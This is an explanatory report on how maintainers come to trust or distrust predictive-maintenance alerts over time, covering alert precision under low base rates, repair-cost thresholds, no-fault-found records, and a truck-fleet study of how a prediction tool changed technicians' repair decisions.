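# How maintainers come to trust or distrust AI failure predictions over time

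## What a failure prediction is, and what trusting one means

Predictive maintenance means repairing or replacing a machine part because data forecast that it will fail. Sensors record readings such as temperature, pressure and vibration. Software compares these with past records and issues an alert, which is a message that a failure is likely or that a reading has passed a limit. Airlines, railways, truck fleets, factories and armed forces all use some version of this. A person usually still decides what to do about the alert. That person may be a technician, a sailor, a planner in an office or an analyst watching the data from another city, and this report calls all of them maintainers.

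*Military Readiness* (2022), a review of predictive maintenance in the American armed forces by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses a vehicle tyre to show how the practice differs from older ones. Under reactive maintenance, the driver runs the tyre until it fails, and a failure at speed can damage the suspension and injure people. Under preventive maintenance, a mechanic changes the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years regardless of condition, which wastes some good rubber. Under condition-based maintenance, the mechanic measures the tread and changes the tyre once it has worn to a set depth. Predictive maintenance adds a forecast of when this particular tyre will fail, based on sensor readings and past records, and the garage books the change shortly before then.

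Predictive maintenance is part of the broader practice of condition-based maintenance, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. GAO lists five terms used across the US military services and counts them all as predictive maintenance. Most machines get a mixture of maintenance approaches, because maintainers don't forecast the life of minor parts such as cab light bulbs.

The software often detects something less specific than an impending failure. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, define an anomaly as a significant departure from a machine's normal state, a fault as a departure beyond what is acceptable, and a failure as a fault that permanently disrupts the machine's function. An engine running hot while hauling a full load uphill in August is an anomaly, but the engine may be perfectly healthy. Many systems start by detecting anomalies,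 so some of their alerts concern machines that are only working in unusual conditions. A fault code is simpler than any of these systems. It is a message that the machine's own computer issues when a reading meets a fixed rule, such as exceeding a temperature limit.

### The path of an alert

Modern machines produce far more data than a person can read. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied several hundred technicians who maintain heavy trucks for an American consumer-goods company. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day, and a typical technician is responsible for 30 to 60 trucks, which adds up to at least 120,000 measurements and 300 codes a day. In March 2020 the company bought a prediction tool, which Harris and Yellen call PredictFix. It issues an alert when it computes, from the same data, a high risk that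 a component will fail. The technicians could already see all of this data, and the tool only puts it into a form they may find easier to use.

Between the truck and the repair there are several points at which an alert can die, and different people control them.

Failure predictions depend on sensor readings reaching the system that analyses them. One of the 13 experts interviewed for *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors* (Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples, 2017) described a site with no mobile signal, where staff had to fetch the data on a memory stick. US Navy officials told GAO that they had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second aboard ship, with limited bandwidth for sending the data ashore.

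The developer, who may work for an outside supplier, also usually decides how high a risk must be before the software issues an alert, and the maintainer never hears about risks below that threshold. In the truck fleet, managers labelled engine overheating and cylinder head failure as high-severity alerts and a coolant leak as medium, without input from the algorithm.

When a company monitors its machines remotely, an analyst may see the alert before the workshop does. Golightly and colleagues heard that few systems could deliver a complete decision, so a person has to judge whether the detected pattern matters for a particular machine, given its quirks and how its owner uses it. If the analyst thinks it doesn't matter, they can close the alert without the technician ever hearing of it.

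Planners then need a part, a crew and a maintenance slot. For a wind turbine, Pashami and colleagues point out, they also need transport to the site and weather calm enough for work on a tall tower. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker aircraft. Military supply works partly by exchange, in which a unit hands in a worn part for overhaul and draws a good one. This is part of the problem, because a unit that acts on a forecast asks for the replacement while the old part is still on the aircraft. Budget holders can stop the whole system, because a prediction tool may take five years to prove its worth and a maintenance budget may run for only twelve months.

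Finally, the technician has to weigh the breakdown risk against labour, parts, workshop space and the delivery the truck would miss, because PredictFix signals only the risk and not the cost. An override is a decision against what the system indicates, either ignoring an alert or repairing without one. Officials from all four US military services told GAO that overburdened staff hesitate to work on something that has not broken yet. Similar resistance occurs outside the military. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier research has repeatedly found maintenance decision-makers refusing a system's advice.

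Pashami and colleagues claim that a predictive maintenance system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on how operators respond. Theirs is a position paper and includes no measurements to support "much less". The weaker claim, that an accurate alert is useless if it stops somewhere along this path, is hard to dispute.

### Four outcomes

At any moment, a part either is or is not developing a failure, and the system either has or has not issued an alert, which gives four possible outcomes.

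| | A failure is developing | No failure is developing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Missed failure | Correct silence |

A coolant leak alert is correct if the mechanic finds a split hose, and a false alarm if the cooling system is sound. If the engine boils over without an alert beforehand, that is a missed failure. Correct silence is every week in which the truck runs normally and no alert appears, and since nothing happens, nobody has a reason to notice it.

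Precision is the share of alerts that are followed by a real failure or turn out to reflect one. The base rate is how often failures occur per machine in a given period, with or without an alert. When the base rate is low, even a good model can produce mostly false alarms. GAO repeats an airline's claim that its prompts are valid more than 95 percent of the time, but even precision that high doesn't show how many failures came with no prompt.

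Maintainers can't always classify alerts as neatly as the table does, because acting on an alert often destroys the evidence of whether it was correct. On helicopters, a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) records vibration and other data to detect wear. Army officials told GAO that such sensors on an AH-64 Apache detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. They believe the detection may have saved two lives and the aircraft. The alert was probably correct, but no one can be sure because the crew did not fly on to find out. Uncertainty also arises when a mechanic removes a part and the workshop tests it as healthy, a result known as no fault found. The alert may have been false, or the fault may show up only under load.

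### Trust and behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trusting a system from doing what it recommends, though people in the trade often say "trusting the system" when they mean the latter. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For a maintainer, this means expecting the system to be right when it matters. Trust plays little part if nothing is at stake or if the maintainer can check everything directly.

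Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk on someone, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See treat it as an attitude. In the sequence they take from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a technician has found a bad part behind three of the last four overheating alerts. She believes these alerts are usually right, trusts them, and intends to bring in the next truck that gets one. But that truck is 400 miles away with a full load, so she lets it run. Anyone reading the repair log would conclude that she distrusted the tool. A colleague who thinks the tool is useless may repair on every alert because his manager checks. Lee and See list workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation, and operators' confidence in their own skill among the factors that come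 between trust and action. The distinction between trust and action matters for field evidence because most of it consists of repair logs or similar records.

They also say that trust can rest on the system's record so far (performance), an understanding of how it works (process), or a sense of why its designers built it (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of these is more fragile. A maintainer who knows only the record has no other reason to trust the system when the record turns bad. This may be why Golightly and colleagues' interviewees expected users to lose trust in "black box" products, whose workings the supplier keeps hidden, and eventually to reject them. Some trust also comes from reputation and gossip, which set its starting level before a person has seen any alerts.

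The standard terms for behaviour that goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as overreliance on it, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. (They add abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to the people who must do the rest.) Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is a set of paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm threshold. Alarm fatigue, a slower or rarer response to alerts after many that needed no action, is a familiar form of disuse. Whether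 ignoring an alert counts as disuse depends on the system. If nine alerts in ten are false and the failure has minor consequences, ignoring them can be sensible.

For warning systems, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) made a further distinction standard, between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, as when a technician calls a truck in after an overheating alert. Reliance is refraining from extra checks when the system is silent, as when she skips an engine inspection she would otherwise have done because no alert has appeared. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on automation.) A person can do one without the other. A mechanic may respond to every alert and still open up every engine on schedule because he doubts the tool would catch everything. Compliance and reliance also depend on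 different experience, since false alarms help indicate whether alerts deserve a response and missed failures help indicate whether silence is safe.

The distinction grew out of a laboratory experiment that Meyer reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light whose validity varied. They partly adjusted their responses to the light's validity, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. Their task was very different from work in a truck depot, and Meyer offered the distinction only as a possible one at that stage.

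### Two meanings of calibration

A prediction is calibrated when its stated probability matches how often the event happens. If a model gives each of 100 trucks a 20 percent chance of breaking down this month, about 20 of them should break down. Calibrated trust is as high as the system's accuracy warrants. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads to disuse. The keywords of a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) include the related terms appropriate, warranted and justified trust.

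Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. Maintainers may ignore a model whose probabilities are right, or correctly distrust a bad one. Often they cannot check the probabilities because they never see them. A PredictFix alert has a high or medium severity label that managers assigned to its whole category, so a technician cannot compare the label with how often failures occur.

Calibrated trust can also be more or less specific. Lee and See call it functionally specific when it matches a system's separate abilities, as when a technician believes the coolant alerts but discounts the cylinder head ones. They call it temporally specific when it follows changes in ability over time, for instance after a sensor starts to drift. A technician whose overall opinion of the tool is about right can still misjudge its separate abilities and miss changes in them.

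### Why time matters

A technician who looks at 30 to 60 trucks a week with the same tool decides whether to repair or wait roughly 1,500 to 3,000 times a year. The technician's trust in the tool at the end of that year depends on what happened during it, and Lee and See likewise treat trust as dependent on history.

Most research has measured trust at a single point in time. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, observed that most studies had measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most empirical work on AI-assisted decisions still evaluates its interventions within single sessions. In research on robots, a review cited in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) found that people met the robot more than once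 in only 5 of 96 studies.

Studies with several sessions can measure how trust changes between sessions, which single-session studies cannot. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), 23 people drove with partial automation five times. Their average trust rose slightly during most drives and fell slightly between them, though the group was small. An Eindhoven dissertation, *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, found that people grew more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they became familiar with it, and warned that this tolerance was not always appropriate.

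Long exposure does not guarantee much learning either. According to *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), the range of situations in which a driver has seen the system operate matters more than hours or distance. This is a problem for maintainers, because most weeks are alike and serious failures are rare. A technician may work with a tool for two years and see it used on a failing cylinder head only once.

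Field data from maintenance cover long periods. Harris and Yellen follow the truck fleet for twenty months, starting a year after the tool arrived. They observe alerts, sensor data, repairs and breakdowns, and use these to estimate the technicians' beliefs about breakdown risk. In Lee and See's sequence, such beliefs come one step before trust.

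## Why a good predictor can still be wrong most of the time

Maintainers learn about a prediction tool mostly by seeing which alerts turn out to be right. When failures are rare, most of a useful tool's alerts can be false, and a maintainer who doesn't expect this can easily think the tool is broken.

### From detection rate to precision

The precision of an alert depends on the base rate and two other numbers. The detection rate is the share of failures that an alert precedes. The false alert rate is the share of trouble-free periods in which an alert appears anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines all three:

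precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alert rate × (1 − base rate))

The part before the division sign is how often a correct alert occurs, and the part after it is how often any alert occurs.

Harris and Yellen report all three numbers for their truck fleet, measured in truck-weeks (one truck for one week). High-severity alerts preceded 21.4 percent of engine breakdowns and appeared in 2.3 percent of truck-weeks without a breakdown. About 1.7 percent of truck-weeks had a breakdown. Correct alerts occurred in 0.214 × 0.017 = 0.36 percent of truck-weeks and false ones in 0.023 × 0.983 = 2.26 percent, which gives a precision of about 14 percent.

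The same sum is easier to follow in whole trucks. About 190 trucks accumulate 10,000 truck-weeks in a year, and at these rates the year looks like this:

| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-severity alert** | 36 | 226 | 262 |
| **No high-severity alert** | 134 | 9,604 | 9,738 |
| **Total** | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

Roughly six in seven high-severity alerts are not followed by a breakdown, and 79 percent of breakdowns happen without a high-severity alert. Some of the trucks that broke down without one had a medium-severity alert, which the table leaves out. A technician with 45 trucks would see about 61 high-severity alerts in a year, eight or nine of them followed by a breakdown, and would also deal with about 31 breakdowns that had no high-severity alert beforehand.

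Yet the alert is very informative. A truck with a high-severity alert has a 14 percent chance of breaking down that week, compared with about 1.4 percent for a truck without one. Few other signals in the workshop can identify a tenfold difference in risk.

Although the false alert rate is only 2.3 percent, 86 percent of alerts are false, because the 2.3 percent is a share of healthy truck-weeks. Healthy truck-weeks outnumber breakdown weeks by 58 to one, so false alerts on 2.3 percent of them far outnumber correct alerts on a fifth of the breakdowns. With the same detection and false alert rates, precision would be 51 percent in a fleet of worn-out trucks where 10 percent of truck-weeks had a breakdown. In a fleet of new trucks with a base rate of 0.2 percent, it would be less than 2 percent, and the two workshops would form very different opinions of the same software.

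Aviation is at the difficult end of this range. Engineers design major aircraft components not to fail often, as data scientists at Boeing point out (Wang, Puigh and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data*). The rarity of failures lowers precision and leaves developers with few examples for training a model.

Because failures are rare, accuracy, meaning the share of all cases the tool gets right, is also nearly useless as a measure. In the table, the presence or absence of a high-severity alert matches the outcome in 9,640 of 10,000 truck-weeks, or 96.4 percent, but a tool that never issued an alert would score 98.3 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy to technicians who find that six in seven alerts are false alarms.

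### When 14 percent is enough to act

A 14 percent chance of a breakdown may or may not justify a repair, depending on what each would cost. If the technician repairs, the company pays the repair cost for certain. If she waits, it pays the breakdown cost with some probability. So she should repair when

probability of breakdown > repair cost ÷ breakdown cost

Harris and Yellen estimate that the ratio of repair cost to breakdown cost averaged 0.115 while technicians had the tool. People at the company put the cost of a breakdown at $5,000 to $10,000, including late deliveries and annoyed drivers. At $5,000, the average ratio implies a $575 repair. Putting off the repair of a truck with a high-severity alert has an expected cost of 14 percent of $5,000, or $700, so the average repair is just worth doing. Without an alert, the expected cost is about $70, and hardly any engine repair costs that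 little.

The ratio varies widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.102. When parts run out or workshops fill up, a repair that would have cost $575 last week can cost the equivalent of $1,000 this week. The ratio is then 0.2, and letting the truck run is the better decision. If the ratio is normally distributed, as Harris and Yellen assume, it exceeds 14 percent about four times in ten. A technician who understood the tool perfectly, but knew nothing else about the truck, would then leave about that share of high-severity alerts alone.

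That share is probably too high, because 14 percent understates how accurate the alerts are. When a technician acts on an alert and prevents a breakdown, the truck-week is recorded as an alert with no breakdown, just like a false alarm. Technicians repaired 36.6 percent of trucks in the week of a high-severity alert. Excluding those roughly 96 cases from the 262 leaves 166. If all 36 breakdowns were among them, the risk on the trucks that technicians left alone was about 22 percent. It may have been higher on the trucks they chose to repair. At 22 percent, the cost ratio would justify waiting only about one time in eight. Nobody can determine the exact figure from these records, because technicians were already responding to the alerts.

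Harris and Yellen infer the 0.115 ratio from what technicians did, assuming that technicians' beliefs about breakdown risk were right on average, so it reflects costs as the technicians perceived them. It also includes the effect of a repair on later weeks. A technician who underestimated the cost of a missed delivery would appear to have a high ratio, and her decisions would look more sensible than they were.

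Even a perfect alert doesn't always tell a technician whether to make a repair. Suppose a tool issues an alert exactly when the risk of a breakdown exceeds 8 percent. If the repair costs 5 percent as much as a breakdown, an alert means the repair is worthwhile. If it costs 20 percent as much, the technician also needs to know whether the risk is 10 percent or 40. When there is no alert, a repair at 20 percent isn't worthwhile, but one at 5 percent might be. Harris and Yellen conclude that technicians should combine alerts with the sensor data and their knowledge of costs, even where the alerts make the best possible use of the data.

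### Moving the threshold

The software issues an alert when the risk score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also creates more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Random guessing would produce a diagonal line, and a better model's curve comes closer to the corner that represents detecting every failure with no false alarms.

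The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen breakdown week higher than a randomly chosen week without a breakdown, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Harris and Yellen trained their own model on the fleet's data and got 0.778. PredictFix's high-severity alerts lie close to that model's curve, so the data would have allowed little improvement on them at a false alert rate of 2.3 percent. The medium-severity alerts lie well below the curve. Harris and Yellen attribute the remaining uncertainty to human and environmental factors that neither they nor the technicians can observe or predict.

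The next table shows how results might change with other thresholds over the same 10,000 truck-weeks. Only the middle row is fleet data. The strict and loose rows are illustrations, consistent with a model of about the same quality.

| Threshold | Breakdowns caught | Breakdowns missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 158 | 49 | 20% |
| High-severity alerts | 36 | 134 | 226 | 14% |
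| Loose | 85 | 85 | 1,475 | 5% |

A maintainer who complains about false alarms wants the threshold in the top row, and one who has just been surprised by a breakdown wants the one in the bottom row. No threshold satisfies both, so resolving both complaints would take a better model or better sensors.

The best row depends on what answering an alert involves. If every alert leads to a $575 repair that prevents the breakdown, the loose setting costs about $1.3 million in repairs and breakdowns, against $820,000 for the high-severity setting and $850,000 for having no alerts at all. If a $50 inspection reliably shows whether the truck needs the repair, the loose setting costs about $550,000 and the high-severity one $700,000, so the loose setting is cheapest even though 19 in 20 of its alerts are wrong. Real inspections are less reliable, and Wang and colleagues list failures that follow a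 negative inspection among the things airlines count when they judge an alert.

Airlines face the same trade-off. *Assessing the Benefits of Advanced Analytics on Maintenance Processes and Costs* (Hall, 2019), a Boeing presentation, describes it as one between precision and recall (another word for the detection rate). Airlines pay for low precision when they send healthy parts for testing, and for low recall when they make unscheduled removals they could have avoided.

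Ordinary fault codes show what it is like to work with a very loose alert setting. The median truck in the fleet produced 136 codes a month, from several thousand factory-programmed rules, and technicians told Harris and Yellen that the rate of false positives was extremely high. Only about 40 percent of truck-months had at least one PredictFix alert.

Since the costs decide which errors matter, a developer can train a model on the costs directly. *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (Xie, Abdin and Fang, 2025) reports that the usual method, fitting a model first and then choosing the best action from its predictions, led to inconsistent and worse maintenance decisions when the predicted probabilities were off. Tuning the model for the quality of the final decision cut average regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible choice, by up to 22 percent in a case study of turbofan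 engines.

### What counts as a false alarm

All of this assumes that someone can sort alerts into true and false, and in a workshop that is often a judgement call.

Timing is one reason. Harris and Yellen count an alert as correct only if the truck breaks down in the same week. If a truck gets an alert on Friday and breaks down the next Tuesday, that counts as a false alarm in one week and a missed failure in the next, though the driver would call it a good warning. Measured precision would rise with a longer window and fall with a shorter one. Counting by the day would also have left a breakdown in fewer than 0.25 percent of cases, too few for most models to learn from. Wang and colleagues describe models that forecast whether a component will fail within, for example, 30 days. These predictions can flip between yes and no on consecutive flights, so developers merge them into a single alert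 before an airline sees them. The way they merge them changes how many alerts can be wrong.

An alert can also be right about the aircraft and wrong about the part. Maintainers under time pressure often replace every unit that might be responsible. Changing three units to cure one fault creates two cases of no fault found (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014, *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*). Over 70 maintainers on seven Royal Air Force fleets described the same habit to Hockley and Lacey (2017, *A research study of no fault found (NFF) in the Royal Air Force*), as well as changing a unit because it happened to be in stock. The squadron gets its aircraft back quickly, and the cost of testing healthy units falls on someone further down the repair chain. Because the technician's decision reflects only part of the repair cost, she will replace more parts than the air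 force would want.

In 1993 British Airways suspected that a third of its unscheduled part removals ended with no fault found, and it set up a task force to investigate. According to Khan and colleagues, the 1992 data put the figure at 13.8 percent, costing £17.6 million a year. For avionics, the aircraft's electronics, it was 26.6 percent. Most avionics engineers estimate 30 to 50 percent for a given system, and rates for some naval avionics reach 60 percent. The British Airways figures are old and cover removals of every kind, including those that no prediction prompted, but they still give a sense of how often a workshop cannot confirm the reason for removing a part.

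More recent work shows how much the no-fault-found (NFF) rate depends on the counting method. Pelham and Hockley (2017), in *Analysis of short form maintenance records for NFF using NLP, phrase matching*, used maintainers' own labels, expert judgement and automated reading of the written records, since relying on experts alone to sort records is slow and costly. Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, gives rates from 7 to 20 percent of maintenance work orders, depending on the method. Three methods together marked 23.7 percent, more than any one of them alone, so they identified partly different jobs.

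A healthy test result can mean that no fault existed or that the test missed one. Pelham treats the two cases as separate errors because a missed fault sends a defective part back into service. Maintainers told Hockley and Lacey that ground tests cannot reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of flight, so every check can miss a fault that appears only in the air. In 2005 an intermittent fault in a fuel-level sensor delayed a space shuttle launch by three weeks, and NASA returned the system to service without finding the cause. Someone could have cited a clean test as grounds for recording a warning of that fault as false.

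Prediction may make the problem worse. An industry figure interviewed by AIR International (2023) warned that removing parts early could raise the rate of no fault found. A part that an airline removes weeks before it would have failed has had less time to wear, so its damage may still be within the limits of the workshop's test. The workshop may then find no fault even though the warning was correct, and this is more likely the earlier the warning comes.

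Written records add to the distortion. Hockley and Lacey's interviewees believed that their colleagues under-reported "no fault found" results, out of pride or because they felt pressure to show that they had done something. Some wrote phrases like "tested satis" instead, which kept the case out of the statistics. Developers build their models from records like these, and Wang and colleagues note that developers may exclude parts with no fault found when they list the failures a model should learn to predict. If one of those parts had an intermittent fault, it will appear healthy in the developer's data, and an alert that correctly detected the fault will count as a false alarm.

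## When technicians follow an alert and when they override it

A technician who gets a high-severity alert can bring the truck in, or let it run because she doubts the alert or has no free workshop bay. Harris and Yellen had the repair records, alerts and sensor data for every truck in the fleet they studied, so they could see what technicians did each week but not why. They also had six months of records from before the company bought PredictFix, which let them compare decisions with and without the tool.

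### The fleet's records

The data cover about 700 heavy trucks from September 2019 to March 2020 (4,406 truck-weeks) and from March 2021 to November 2022 (16,925 truck-weeks). The tool's first year of use falls between these periods. The company generally keeps only six months of sensor data at a time, and the earlier data are available because a software supplier restored an old snapshot.

The data from the two periods include 1.3 billion sensor measurements, 8.3 million fault codes and nearly 3,000 alerts. Harris and Yellen count only engine repairs that a technician chose to do, which leaves out scheduled servicing. They also exclude the three weeks after each repair or breakdown, because the work orders for one job can span several weeks.

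### Repairs in the week of an alert

Harris and Yellen use an event study to measure how the chance of a repair changes around the time of a high-severity alert. They compare the week of the alert with the week before, adjusting for differences between trucks and for changes over time that affect the whole fleet.

Some of the increase would have happened without the tool, because technicians could already see the sensor data and fault codes. To measure how much, Harris and Yellen trained a model on the same data to reproduce PredictFix's alerts, and it matched them very closely (AUC 0.977). They then ran the model on the earlier period to find the weeks in which PredictFix would have issued an alert. In those weeks technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than the week before. In the later period the increase was 26.3 points. They estimate that the alerts account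 for the difference of 18 points, which is large compared with the 10.5 percent chance of a repair in any given week.

The true effect may be smaller. The 26.3 points come from reproduced alerts, which Harris and Yellen used in both periods to keep the comparison even. With the real alerts, the later increase was 19.7 points, and subtracting the earlier 8.3 would leave about 11. Harris and Yellen don't think errors in the reproduced alerts explain much, since such errors should normally shrink an estimate.

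Technicians repaired the truck in only 36.6 percent of the weeks with a high-severity alert and waited in the other 63 percent. If they had followed the previous section's cost calculation using the alert alone, they would have waited in about 13 to 40 percent of those weeks.

Not all of that 63 percent are overrides. A technician who schedules the repair for the following week appears in the data as not having done it. A technician who inspects the truck and finds nothing wrong may appear the same way. Others will have wanted to do the repair but lacked the part, and military crews have also left prompts unanswered for practical reasons. Harris and Yellen add that technicians may not notice most alerts, or may misunderstand what produces them.

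Technicians responded much less to medium-severity alerts, which are also much poorer predictors. Estimated by the same method, these alerts raised the chance of a repair by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 18 for high-severity alerts. This pattern would appear whether technicians had learned which alerts to believe or were simply following the managers' labels. Testing which explanation is right would require a mislabeled category, such as a medium alert that predicted breakdowns well, and data on whether technicians came to treat it as serious.

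### Separating beliefs from costs

The tool made no visible difference to the fleet's overall repair and breakdown rates. Technicians repaired trucks in 10.8 percent of truck-weeks before the tool and 10.5 percent after. Breakdowns rose from 1.4 percent to 1.7 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The later period fell during the pandemic, when parts and labour were harder to get and repairs were more expensive. The average engine work order rose by $128 from about $600, and workshops had 12 percent more open jobs per truck. Higher costs should lead technicians to repair less and accept more breakdowns, which could hide an improvement in their judgement. But the flat record could equally mean that the tool did not help, so any claim that it did depends on a model that can separate technicians' beliefs about risk from the cost of repairs.

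This is hard because only the repairs are visible. If a workshop repairs fewer trucks than last year, its technicians may think the trucks are safer, or they may find repairs more costly. Harris and Yellen start from the previous section's repair rule, with the technician's perceived risk in place of the true one. Some costs never reach the records, such as the trouble caused by a part that is out of stock, and they treat these as random. The rule then becomes a probability:

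chance of a repair = Λ(θ × (perceived risk − recorded cost ratio))

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number θ is larger when the random costs vary less, so that decisions follow the perceived risk more closely. From there they proceed in steps:

1. They find something that changes the cost of a repair but has no bearing on the engine, such as the number of open jobs at the workshop. How far repairs drop when the workshop fills up shows how much technicians weigh that cost.
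2. They look at how repairs respond to sensor readings and fault codes when the workshop is equally busy. A high oil temperature matters to the technician mainly because it changes the risk she perceives. It can also change the bill, so they estimate the bill separately from records of labour and parts.
3. They allow for the future. A repair this week makes another one next week less likely, and they count that effect as part of the repair's value.
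4. They set the scale. The earlier steps show how technicians rank trucks by risk but not how large they think the risks are, as with a thermometer that has no numbers on it. Two assumptions supply the fixed points: technicians' perceived risks are right on average, and there is some truck condition they consider free of risk.

They do this separately for each period, which gives one set of beliefs without the tool and one with it. Apart from the fleet-wide average, these steps use no information about which trucks broke down. If the beliefs predict breakdowns anyway, that is some evidence that the method works.

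These "beliefs" are the levels of perceived risk that would explain the technicians' repair decisions. The model assigns the same low perceived risk to a technician who never saw an alert and one who read it and dismissed it, because both leave the truck running. The method therefore cannot measure trust in Lee and See's sense, or distinguish technicians who distrust an alert from those who missed it because they had too many messages.

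### Better judgement of risk, fewer repairs

Harris and Yellen compared the two sets of beliefs with actual breakdowns. They used only weeks in which nobody repaired the truck, because a repair usually prevents the breakdown that would have shown whether the belief was right. They also simulated 500,000 truck-years of decisions at the earlier period's repair costs, both for technicians holding each set of beliefs and for an ideal technician who knows the risk as well as the data allow.

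| | Without the tool | With the tool | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of trucks by risk (AUC) | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Calibration slope | 0.233 | 0.814 | 1 |
| Truck-weeks with a wrong decision | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Yearly cost per truck above the ideal | $283 | $43 | $0 |

The ideal in the first row is Harris and Yellen's model from the previous section. Technicians closed 59 percent of their gap to that model when they used the tool.

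The calibration slope compares differences in perceived risk with differences in actual risk, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a breakdown divided by the chance of none). For example, if technicians' behaviour before the tool was introduced implied risks of 10 percent for one truck and 1 percent for another, Harris and Yellen's estimates imply that such trucks broke down in 2.4 percent and 1.4 percent of weeks. A tenfold difference in perceived risk therefore corresponded to less than a twofold difference in actual risk. For the same perceived risks in the later period, the estimated breakdown rates are 6.9 percent and 1.0 percent.

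Much of the low slope before the tool comes from scatter. Technicians put trucks with very different real risks at the same level, which flattens the slope, so a low slope doesn't mean that they exaggerated every difference in risk. After correcting for scatter, Harris and Yellen estimate a slope of 0.90 before the tool and 0.98 after. The technicians' sense of scale was therefore already fairly good, and their ability to tell which trucks were in danger improved most.

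In the simulation, technicians with the tool cost the company $240 less per truck per year than technicians without it. The ideal technician would have saved another $43, so the tool achieved 85 percent of the saving possible from better decisions with this fleet's data. The $240 saving is based on a breakdown cost of $5,000, and it doubles to $480 if a breakdown costs $10,000. Both savings are before subtracting what the company pays for PredictFix.

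All of the saving came from repairs that technicians no longer did. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60, equivalent to one extra $5,000 breakdown a year for every 83 trucks. Without the tool, technicians overestimated the risk by ten percentage points or more in 2.2 percent of truck-weeks, which sometimes led them to do expensive repairs on trucks that didn't need them. These overestimates almost disappeared with the tool.

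PredictFix's larger benefit was showing technicians which trucks to leave alone, although the managers had bought it to find trucks in danger. In Meyer's terms, the benefit came more from reliance than from compliance, so measuring how often technicians follow the tool's alerts would miss most of its value.

The low error rate is also weak evidence that technicians were right to ignore alerts. Over 10,000 truck-weeks, technicians wait instead of repairing after about 166 high-severity alerts, while the simulated technician with the tool makes about 150 wrong decisions of all kinds. Many of the ignored alerts could therefore have deserved a repair even with a low overall error rate. Harris and Yellen find that most of the remaining mistakes are close calls that cost little, but they do not assess the ignored alerts separately.

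### How firm the estimates are

The estimated saving has changed from draft to draft. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization* (June 2023), Harris reported that the tool narrowed the gap between actual and best possible costs by 79 percent. That October, Harris (2023) put the saving at $343 to $686 per truck per year, with only 5 percent more attainable. The estimate fell to $240 to $480 in the January 2024 draft, and Harris (2025) still listed the paper as a working paper in July 2025. The thesis used a neural network to estimate technicians' beliefs and the 2024 paper used a simpler formula, so the amounts evidently depend on modelling choices. Both attribute the whole gain to avoided repairs.

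The ranking result is the most secure because, unlike the dollar figures, it does not depend on the two assumptions that set the scale. But it still compares one fleet before and after, with no comparison fleet that went without the tool. Technicians may have gained experience in the intervening year, or the company may have hired better ones. Some of the trucks were also different, since the earlier data cover 530 and the later data 693. The event study is less vulnerable to these problems because it shows repairs rising in the weeks of the alerts.

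Harris and Yellen must also assume that technicians know nothing about breakdown risk beyond what the sensors and fault codes record. They defend this by citing how much data the trucks record. A mechanic might object that drivers report odd noises and that a leak can leave a puddle under the truck. If a technician repairs a truck because the driver smelled burning, the model will attribute the repair to a repair cost that happened to be low, rather than to what she knew about the risk.

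Harris and Yellen raise another possible explanation for the drop in needless repairs. The company has rewarded technicians for how well their vehicles perform, and a nervous technician might repair too much to avoid blame for breakdowns. Once the tool is in use, she can point to the absence of an alert if a truck breaks down. She may then repair less without having learned anything about engines or come to trust the tool. Because this excuse covers only trucks without an alert, the data would look the same as if she had become better at judging risk.

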